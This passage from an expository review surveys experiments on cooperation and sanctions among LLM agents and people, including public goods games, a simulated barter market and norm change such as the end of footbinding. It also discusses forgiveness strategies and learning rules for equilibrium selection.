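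The starting mix matters here, as it does when a population can settle on either grim trigger or always defecting. An equal mix of these six models apparently contained enough cooperators for cooperation to spread. A population that began with almost all defectors could have moved toward defection instead.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that imitation can also destroy cooperation. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs, some under selfish instructions and some under collective ones. Then 512 simulated users tended to copy the model and type of instruction used by higher-earning peers. The games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

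In a public goods game, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible welfare gain and groups of 64 achieved 4%. A contributor gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. A player in a large anonymous group also can't retaliate against a free rider without hurting everyone else. Copying successful players promotes cooperation only when cooperators are the successful ones, which they were not in the large groups.

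### Fines and rewards

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a choice that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had given people in 2006. In every one of 15 rounds, each of seven copies of the same model chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The experiment multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay 1 token to give another agent 1 token or to take 3 away.

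Including an extra 20 tokens meant for sanctions, an agent gets 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys 4 tokens. The average loss to punishment can therefore be calculated from the reported contributions and payoffs.

| Model | Mean contribution | Punishments per reward | Mean payoff | Tokens lost to punishment |
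| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two o1 models contributed 5 tokens or fewer in more than half of their decisions, while the four conventional models never did. But o3-mini at its low and medium settings mostly gave about half its tokens and rarely free-rode. Tewolde and colleagues found that by 2026, models without reasoning also defected when no mechanism was in place, so reasoning alone does not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

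GPT-4o contributed the least of the conventional models but had the highest payoff, because it hardly punished anyone. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed enough to gain 7.5 tokens each but lost more than that to punishment, so they ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have received if nobody had contributed. This result comes from a single run. It can't have been a bad equilibrium in the strict sense, because an agent could always secure 40 tokens by moving to the group without sanctions and contributing nothing.

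All the models used more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed about as much as people did and nearly always chose the group with sanctions, but similar contributions don't imply similar motives. People may punish because they are angry at free riders, while a model may prefer rewards because of how its developer trained it. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

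Fines did not raise contributions in a study of smaller models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used around the world. At every size, contributions in the last of ten rounds were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with fines than without. In the human data Teo cites, fines raised final contributions from about 3 tokens to 15.

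The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters fined high contributors more than low ones, while the largest, with 32 billion, did the reverse. Teo regards this result as unstable. Agents showed almost no retaliation, as the correlation between the fines an agent received in one round and those it imposed in the next never exceeded 0.13 in absolute value.

That looks very different from human counter-punishment, but the prompts may explain it. In the prompts that Teo reproduces, an agent deciding whom to punish sees what the others contributed in that round, but not whether anyone has fined it before. The prompts for choosing a contribution don't mention fines. Agents can't respond to a threat they don't know about or retaliate for fines they never see. At most, they could have noticed that their earnings were lower than expected.

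Among language-model agents, as among people, higher contributions don't guarantee higher payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play ten rounds of a public goods game with fines. When the agents could first exchange one-word messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

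### Voluntary sanctions in a marketplace

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) studied this question in trade rather than in simple games. In their simulation, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. They bartered with their neighbours, and an agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Agents could talk in every condition. After round 50, Ng and Shen gradually added 16 scripted agents that always cheated.

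The figures are the total utility of the average honest agent. Each condition had one run of 200 rounds.

| Condition | First 50 rounds, no scripted cheats | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator for individual trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut and form trading links | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
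| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions | 189 | 685 |

With voluntary sanctions, an agent could anonymously pay 1 unit to take 3 from any other agent. Honest agents ended up 43% worse off than when agents could only talk. Ng and Shen attribute this to free riding, with each agent leaving the punishing to others, but they don't report how many sanctions the agents imposed.

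Free riding alone does not explain the result. If nobody had used the sanctions, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone, but it was already 129 units behind after 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived. The agents may have punished one another heavily. Spending about 0.65 units per agent per round on sanctions would account for the whole gap. The option to sanction may also have discouraged trade in some other way, or the run may have gone badly by chance. A count of the sanctions would help distinguish between these explanations.

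Contracts did best in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, but here they did worse than talk alone. Agents made 12,563 trades with talk alone and only 2,717 with contracts. Each contracted trade needed a proposal and a signature, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. A contract that covers a whole one-shot game avoids most of this work.

In the mediation run, 58% of trades went through a mediator, and agents completed the rest without defecting. The prompt also favored mediation by including a sensible mediator design as an example and describing delegation as the agents' "strongest tool against defection".

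### Harmful norms, feuds and exclusion

There is little direct evidence that groups of language-model agents settle into harmful norms, feuds or unjust exclusion, partly because most of the experiments could hardly have produced it. In all four of Tewolde and colleagues' games, a player who defects gets at least the payoff from universal defection, whatever the others do. None of the mechanisms removes the option to defect, so no equilibrium in their benchmark can be worse for any player than universal defection. None of the studies repeats Abbink and colleagues' test, in which people used fines to enforce contributions that made the group poorer.

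The closest example to a harmful norm comes from a simulated fishery in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Agents share a stock of fish that regrows, and each must eat a fixed amount every round. They propose rules in plain language, vote for one, and can give up some of their own resources to punish others. Some agents began with altruistic beliefs, such as a duty to preserve the lake for future generations. Where fish were plentiful, groups of smaller models with these beliefs sometimes caught too little and starved. Groups that began with selfish beliefs tended to last longer.

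The agents thus died from restraint that would have helped them if fish had been scarce. But the researchers supplied the initial beliefs and didn't tell the agents how catches would affect their survival, so the agents may not have known that they could safely catch more. Gupta and colleagues also don't show that punishment kept any agent from fishing more, so the restraint may have been a shared mistake rather than an enforced rule.

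*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a public goods experiment with GPT-4o-mini and three small open models, in which communities of 12 agents formed new groups of four each round. Agents rated one another, and anyone whose average rating fell too low could not join another group. Low contributors got worse ratings, but the communities excluded fewer than 1% of agents. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents on MoltBook, a social platform for AI agents, object in words to posts that break a community's norms. That is a mild sanction, and the finding doesn't show whether the norms are good or bad.

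Players can feud only if they know who punished them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers every round, and both Teo and Ng and Shen kept punishers anonymous. Such anonymity also prevents most feuds among people. The absence of feuds in these studies is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave if they knew who had punished them.

### Prompts, familiar games and short horizons

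Small changes in a prompt can affect contributions more than the mechanism does. Teo gave the same fine four different names. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions averaged 5.9 tokens when the prompt called the fines "points" and 10.7 when it called them "punishment". That difference is twice the largest effect of the fines. With the 7-billion-parameter model, contributions were slightly higher when the prompt called the fines "fees" than when there were no fines.

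Giving an agent a persona, or description of its character, can also change whether it punishes. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents without individual personas always paid to punish a selfish player. With personas, 65% punished when others could see the decision and 49% when nobody could.

Prompts can carry expectations from one game to another. Madmoun and Lahlou gave some groups written lessons from earlier games, including short prisoner's dilemmas in which defection was the equilibrium. All groups then played a game with fines under the same rules and payoffs. Groups given the lessons averaged 154 tokens, compared with 212 for groups that had played no earlier games and 251 for groups that had played the same earlier games but received only bland advice.

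Models' training data also includes a lot of writing about these games, so an agent may recall the standard answer without working out the incentives. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its prominence in the training data may be one reason. Teo's largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the folk theorems would suggest, but it mostly kept contributing even when the prompt announced the final round. Gupta and colleagues withheld the payoff rules from their agents partly to make recall less useful.

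Most of the games were short, lasting five rounds on average in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, ten in Teo's, and 15 in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues'. The results therefore mostly reflect the expectations that agents bring to a game, as groups had little time to drift from one equilibrium to another. Agents that saw only the last three rounds also couldn't have kept punishing an older offence unless the punishment itself left evidence of the conflict in those rounds, as it does when both players keep defecting.

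## What makes the good equilibrium more likely to be reached?

Some negotiation protocols exclude bad equilibria, but groups without such a protocol need a remedy that fits the way they are failing. For example, a forgiving strategy can end a feud, but it doesn't help a group whose members all correctly follow a harmful rule. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as weaker protection against defectors.

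### Forgiving after a mistake

If two players use tit for tat in the running prisoner's dilemma, one mistaken defection starts a feud that lasts until another mistake. Under generous tit for tat, a player still cooperates with some probability g after the other defects. Suppose Ana defects by mistake. Ben forgives her with probability g, and cooperation resumes at once. If he retaliates, Ana forgives him with the same probability. On average, (1 − g)/g retaliations follow the mistake, and each lowers the pair's total payoff by 1 unit.

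Generosity also makes defecting more attractive. A defector gains 1 unit now and, if the other player retaliates, loses 2 in the next round. Cooperation is therefore stable only if 2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1.

| Generosity g | Retaliations after a mistake | Average payoff with 1% mistakes | Lowest δ for cooperation | Payoff per round against a constant defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (tit for tat) | No end until another mistake | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
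| 0.1 | 9 | 1.92 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1.97 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.98 | Not stable for any δ below 1 | 0.50 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the payoff lost to feuds. Forgiving one in three adds only another 0.05 per round and requires players to be much more patient.

One level of generosity also solves tit for tat's credibility problem. At δ = 0.8, a player who forgives 37.5% of defections leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If both players are that generous, retaliating doesn't lower a player's overall payoff, so the threat to retaliate is credible. If they are any less generous, a self-interested victim would rather not retaliate.

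Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after a mistake without randomizing. The players' moves differ in the round of the mistake, so both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. With 1% mistakes, the pair averages 1.97, the same as with g = 1/3. But a constant defector can exploit this strategy every other round, and the strategy is not an equilibrium in the running example. A version that punishes for two rounds is an equilibrium if δ + δ² ≥ 1 (δ of at least 0.62), and the pair then averages 1.95.

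People seem to find strategies of this kind for themselves. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one intended move in eight in the noisiest condition. When the payoffs supported cooperation, many players were lenient, waiting for a second or third defection before they retaliated, and many went back to cooperating after punishing. Leniency makes sense with so much noise, because a partner who always means to cooperate has a one in eight chance of appearing to defect in the next round, but only a one in 64 chance of appearing to defect in both of the next two.

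Leniency also leaves a player open to exploitation. In the running game without noise, a player who knows that the other ignores single defections can defect in every other round and average 2.5 per round, while the lenient player averages 1.

### Punishing together

Forgiveness doesn't help when people punish the wrong targets. One safeguard is to punish only when enough others are willing to join in. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, model this for groups of 18:

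1. When a group forms, punishers pay to signal that they are willing to punish. The signal is expensive enough that bluffing doesn't pay.
2. If a punisher sees at least τ other signals, it cooperates and punishes defectors. Otherwise it defects and punishes nobody.
3. Punishing gets cheaper with numbers, because an outnumbered target can do less harm in return. In the main version, each of m punishers pays k/m², where k is what a lone punisher would pay. Four punishers together spend a quarter of k.

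Punishers gain most in groups that have exactly τ + 1 of them. If one dropped out, punishment would stop and cooperation would collapse, so each has a reason to stay. In larger coalitions, a member could stop punishing without losing the benefits, and in smaller ones, members signal but no punishment follows. The population can therefore settle into a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers. With a quorum of four, groups get about two-thirds of the gains they could get with higher quorums.

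However, a population without punishers is usually stable as well, because a rare punisher lowers its own payoff by sending signals that nobody answers. Boyd and colleagues find that punishers can spread from small numbers if group members are slightly related, the quorum is four or fewer, and the group gains four times what the cooperator loses. Punishers can't spread this way if the group gains only twice what the cooperator loses.

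The model lets punishers target only defectors, so it does not test whether a quorum prevents antisocial punishment. A quorum should stop a lone player with a grudge, but it would not stop a majority that supports a harmful rule. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the raters condemned members who refused to contribute to a wasteful project, so a quorum could easily have enforced contributions to it.

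### Letting everyone see who punished whom

Anonymity protects punishers from revenge, even those who punish unfairly. Kamei and Putterman, in *In Broad Daylight*, tested disclosure instead, with 324 students at Brown University. Groups of four played a public goods game for 15 periods, and a player could pay 1 point to take 3 from another. In some conditions players learned only who had punished them, while in others they saw every punishment in the group.

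Contributions and earnings were lowest when players knew only about fines against themselves, had a separate stage for retaliating, and saw no record of earlier periods. Both were highest when everyone could see all fines, past and present, and could punish anyone in response. In that condition, only 5.6% of fines by higher contributors on lower ones led to retaliation. People fined for contributing little mostly accepted it, while high contributors who were fined often retaliated.

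The history mattered as well as the openness. When players were shown first-stage fines but never learned who punished in the second stage, they often delayed their fines until then, presumably to avoid revenge. That condition did no better than ordinary anonymous fines. Kamei and Putterman found little sign that players punished those who failed to punish, so the improvement did not depend on the second-order punishment that sustains harmful rules in theory. They caution that the result might not hold where a feud can halt all other activity.

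### Starting small and limiting the damage

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she lists the features of the arrangements that lasted, including graduated sanctions, which are small for a first or minor offence and larger for serious or repeated ones. Her cases differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell from them how much graduating the sanctions contributed.

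Abreu's theory implies that players gain nothing by matching the punishment to the offence, but he assumes that everyone sees what happened and nobody makes mistakes. When mistakes occur, players suffer the punishments, and any severity beyond what deters defection is wasted. At δ = 0.9, a punishment in the next round has to take just over 1.1 units from a defector to deter a gain of 1, but the round of mutual fines in the earlier cooperative code takes 5 from each player. With mistakes 1% of the time, the pair averages 1.89 under that code, compared with 1.95 if two rounds of mutual defection replace the fines.

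A cap on severity goes further, because it also raises the lowest payoff that any equilibrium can give a player. Suppose a fine takes 1 unit from the punisher and d from the target, and the penal code is one round of mutual fines. The minmax payoff is 1 − d. Cooperation is stable if δ(2 + d) ≥ 1, and it risk-dominates always defecting if δ(2 + d) ≥ 2. If δ is at least 2/3, grim trigger makes cooperation risk-dominant over always defecting without any fine.

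| δ | Smallest fine that makes cooperation stable | Resulting minmax payoff | Smallest fine that makes it risk dominant | Resulting minmax payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 4.67 | −3.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.6 | None needed | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | None needed | 1 | None needed | 1 |

Patient players can therefore ban fines and lose nothing in this game, but impatient players face a trade-off. At δ = 0.4, capping fines at 0.5 makes cooperation possible but risky, while a cap of 3 makes cooperation the safer choice but also allows equilibria as bad as −2 per round. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is stable even under a total ban, but players who are unsure of each other may well not attempt it.

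A cap on fines can sometimes block harmful rules and leave useful ones in place. A member who withholds a token saves 0.6 in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game and 0.8 in Abbink and colleagues' harmful version. If the group could fine a member at most 0.7 in total for each token withheld, a self-interested member would contribute in the useful game and refuse in the harmful one. The cap has to apply to the total because several small fines can add up to a large one. It would not stop a group from enforcing a useless ritual if skipping it saved a member less than the cap.

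### Leaving a harmful rule together

When a harmful rule is already in force, anyone who abandons it alone gets hurt. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that Chinese reformers ended footbinding by getting families to abandon it together. For centuries, parents had bound young girls' feet so tightly that many could hardly walk as adults, because men's families would not accept a bride with natural feet. Imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed, and the penalties did not change what families expected of one another in the marriage market.

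In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies copied the pledge from 1895, and one eventually had 300,000 members. They also explained the harm binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world did not practise it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919, according to the survey Mackie cites.

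His explanation uses two thresholds. The following payoffs are invented but follow the pattern he describes. Binding is worth a little more when fewer families do it, because it gives a daughter an advantage over her rivals. Natural feet are worth much more when other families accept them.

| Share of other families choosing natural feet | Payoff from binding | Payoff from natural feet |
| --- | --- | --- |
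| 0% | 0 | −4 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |

A group of 40% of families can abandon footbinding together and do as well as when everyone was binding. Once more than 50% have abandoned it, natural feet become the better choice for every family, and the rest follow. Suppose the campaign then convinces people that binding is worth 1 unit less than they thought and natural feet 1 unit more. The tipping point falls from 50% to 25%, so the 40% who have already pledged are more than enough for the rest to follow.

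Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears at the lower threshold. In the table, however, a family at 40% would still gain 0.8 by binding, and the temptation ends only at 50%. Until then, something else has to keep families to the pledge. A family that broke its public pledge would lose honour, and under the promise about sons, its daughter risked exclusion from marriage into the pledged families. The reformers thus used enforcement to escape a bad equilibrium that another form of exclusion had sustained.

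### What happened when others tried it

Mackie predicted that similar pledges would help end female genital cutting, which he thought families continued for the same reason. A year later, without knowing of his article, the village of Malicounda Bambara in Senegal publicly renounced the practice. Women there had taken Tostan's long course in health, literacy and problem-solving. Villagers from nearby Keur Simbara said they could not stop without consulting the ten villages where their relatives lived. In February 1998 representatives of 13 villages with about 8,000 inhabitants made a joint declaration, as Mackie describes in *Female Genital Cutting*.

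Later evaluations found real but incomplete change. The Population Council compared 20 villages that had taken the course with 20 similar ones that had not. According to Ball's summary of the results, the share of participants' daughters aged 5 to 10 who had not been cut rose from 21% to 49%, with no change in the comparison villages. Some of the girls who had been cut may have been cut before the course began, and some of the others may have been cut later, so the figure doesn't cleanly test whether a whole community switches at once.

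*Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme* (Diop, Moreau and Benga, 2008) found that many people stopped practising female genital cutting (FGC) after a public declaration, but that a lack of follow-up was a serious obstacle. It recommended more support for villages that had made declarations and for families that had given up the practice. Tostan also acknowledges, in *The Movement to Abandon FGC*, that declarations do not end cutting completely. If the declarations had moved every village past a tipping point, families should have needed little help to keep from resuming the practice.

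Female genital cutting may not be a pure coordination problem everywhere. If it were, nearly all families in a community would cut their daughters or nearly none would. Charles Efferson's team visited 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira and found rates that were neither very high nor very low, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will it take to end FGM?* (2015). Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,163 adults for *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*. Only 6.3% wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and only 0.5% thought their neighbours would approve of it. But support clustered among people who chatted with, respected or borrowed money from each other, which suggests that personal influence sustained it.

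Cutting had been illegal in Ethiopia since 2005, and uncut women in the area could already marry. An earlier survey there using indirect questions found 22% support, so some people may have hidden their views. The Ethiopian results are therefore evidence against using public declarations to end what remains of the practice in that area, but they can't show what sustained it when nearly everyone followed it.

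Differences between families also affect whom a campaign should recruit. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, study when people who abandon a tradition induce others to follow, and Efferson and Vogt advise against targeting those already open to change. For example, suppose 30 families in a village of 100 will abandon the tradition once 30 others have, 40 will once 60 have, and 30 will only once 70 have. A programme can persuade 30 families directly. If it picks the most willing, nobody else follows. If it picks the most resistant, the willing families follow, which brings the total to 60, and then the remaining 40 follow too. However, resistant families are harder to persuade.

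Another approach is to offer a milder practice as a step towards giving up the harmful one. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the milder practice may instead become a new norm. The outcome depends on how large the social penalties are compared with people's own preferences. In Somalia, a less invasive form of cutting has almost completely replaced the most severe one. This reduces the harm to each girl, but it may leave families in another bad equilibrium.

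### Talking, signals and rules for choosing

Players who want to cooperate may still disagree about what cooperation requires, and messages can settle that disagreement. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016) tested messages in a setting prone to feuds. Their 192 students in Valencia played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In rounds 11 to 20, they could punish each other and then punish back, and everyone kept the same identifier throughout.

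Some groups could attach a message to the first stage of punishment, stating how much people should contribute and choosing one of three reasons. In others, anyone who punished back had to write something to the target. The mean contributions, out of 20, were:

| Messages allowed in rounds 11 to 20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.44 | 10.03 | 5.68 |
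| With the first punishment | 11.14 | 15.03 | 8.12 |
| With the counter-punishment | 8.22 | 15.42 | 9.24 |
| With both | 9.19 | 14.05 | 8.53 |

Groups with messages also earned more in the second half of the middle block. Those that could send a message with the first punishment happened to contribute more from the start, so the clearest evidence comes from the groups that had to write when they punished back, which started slightly below the groups without messages and ended far above them.

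Players who stated a norm asked for about 15 or 16 tokens on average, close to what their groups gave. In over 70% of the messages, players justified the request by saying that everyone would be better off, and in at most a tenth they threatened consequences. Naming a number gives the group a focal point, which a fine alone does not. But contributions fell once punishment and messages were removed. Players can also name a harmful target as easily as a useful one.

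When players want different equilibria, they can agree on a rule for choosing. In the earlier coordination game, one equilibrium gives the players 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. If Ana and Ben let a public coin toss decide, neither would want to ignore the result, because choosing differently from the other player always yields 0.

Players can agree on such a rule more easily before they know whom it will favour. Suppose Ana and Ben will play many such games, and each will have the advantage in half. Always choosing the highest total gives each an average of 2.5, while the coin gives 2.25 and the equal outcome gives 2. Both should prefer the highest total, although they would disagree about it in any single game. Agents that can switch between norms may still agree during play, but an insistent partner can exploit them.

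### Learners designed to find efficient outcomes

The designer of a learning algorithm can also build the selection rule into it. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) does this for no-conflict games, in which the same outcomes are best for every agent. It starts from a stag hunt with two agents. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each, and if both hunt hare, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

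In a stag hunt, an ordinary learner begins with a partner that acts at random. Hunting stag then yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 2.5, so the learner moves towards hare. Its partner does the same, which makes stag even less attractive. Pareto Actor-Critic instead evaluates each move as if the partner will respond in the way best for the learner. Stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, so both agents learn to hunt stag. In tests, the algorithm reached an efficient equilibrium in all 21 distinct no-conflict games with two players and two moves.

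This optimism is justified only if the players' interests agree. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator can get at most 2 and a defector at most 3, so an agent using the same calculation would defect. The method also assumes that the partner reasons the same way. If the partner always hunts hare, the optimistic agent still values stag at 4 and keeps getting 0. Christianos and colleagues prevent this mismatch by training all the agents together with shared information, which is not possible when rival developers build the agents.

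*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that also covers games with conflicting interests. One component, the critic, learns the value of each combination of moves in each situation. Another, the actor, treats these values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies an existing learning rule to them. The choice of rule determines which outcome the agents select in the long run.

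Under one of the rules, from Jason Marden and colleagues, each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its last move, while a discontent one moves at random. When any agent changes its move, an agent with payoff r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where ε is a small number. If we divide the payoffs in the running prisoner's dilemma example by 3 and set ε = 0.01, the chance that both agents become content is 4.6% after mutual cooperation, 1% after one exploits the other and 0.2% after mutual defection. The agents therefore tend to settle on the outcome with the highest total payoff, which here is mutual cooperation, even though it is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

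Zhang and colleagues compared this mood-based rule with log-linear learning, in which agents usually choose the better reply and make large mistakes less often than small ones. Agents using each rule played a two-stage stag hunt that paid each player 3.75 for a stag and 1 if both hunted hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, the mood-based learners moved towards stag, while the log-linear learners moved towards hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

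Marden's rule does not require shared interests, but every group of agents must be affected by what the others do. Every agent must also run the rule and observe everyone's moves. If Ben's agent always defects in the example above, Ana's ends up defecting more than 80% of the time. This limits how much Ben can exploit Ana's agent, but the two agents no longer cooperate. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, as mistakes become very rare and play continues indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues do not establish how long convergence takes, and long waiting times are also a problem for rules that make agents with low payoffs explore more.
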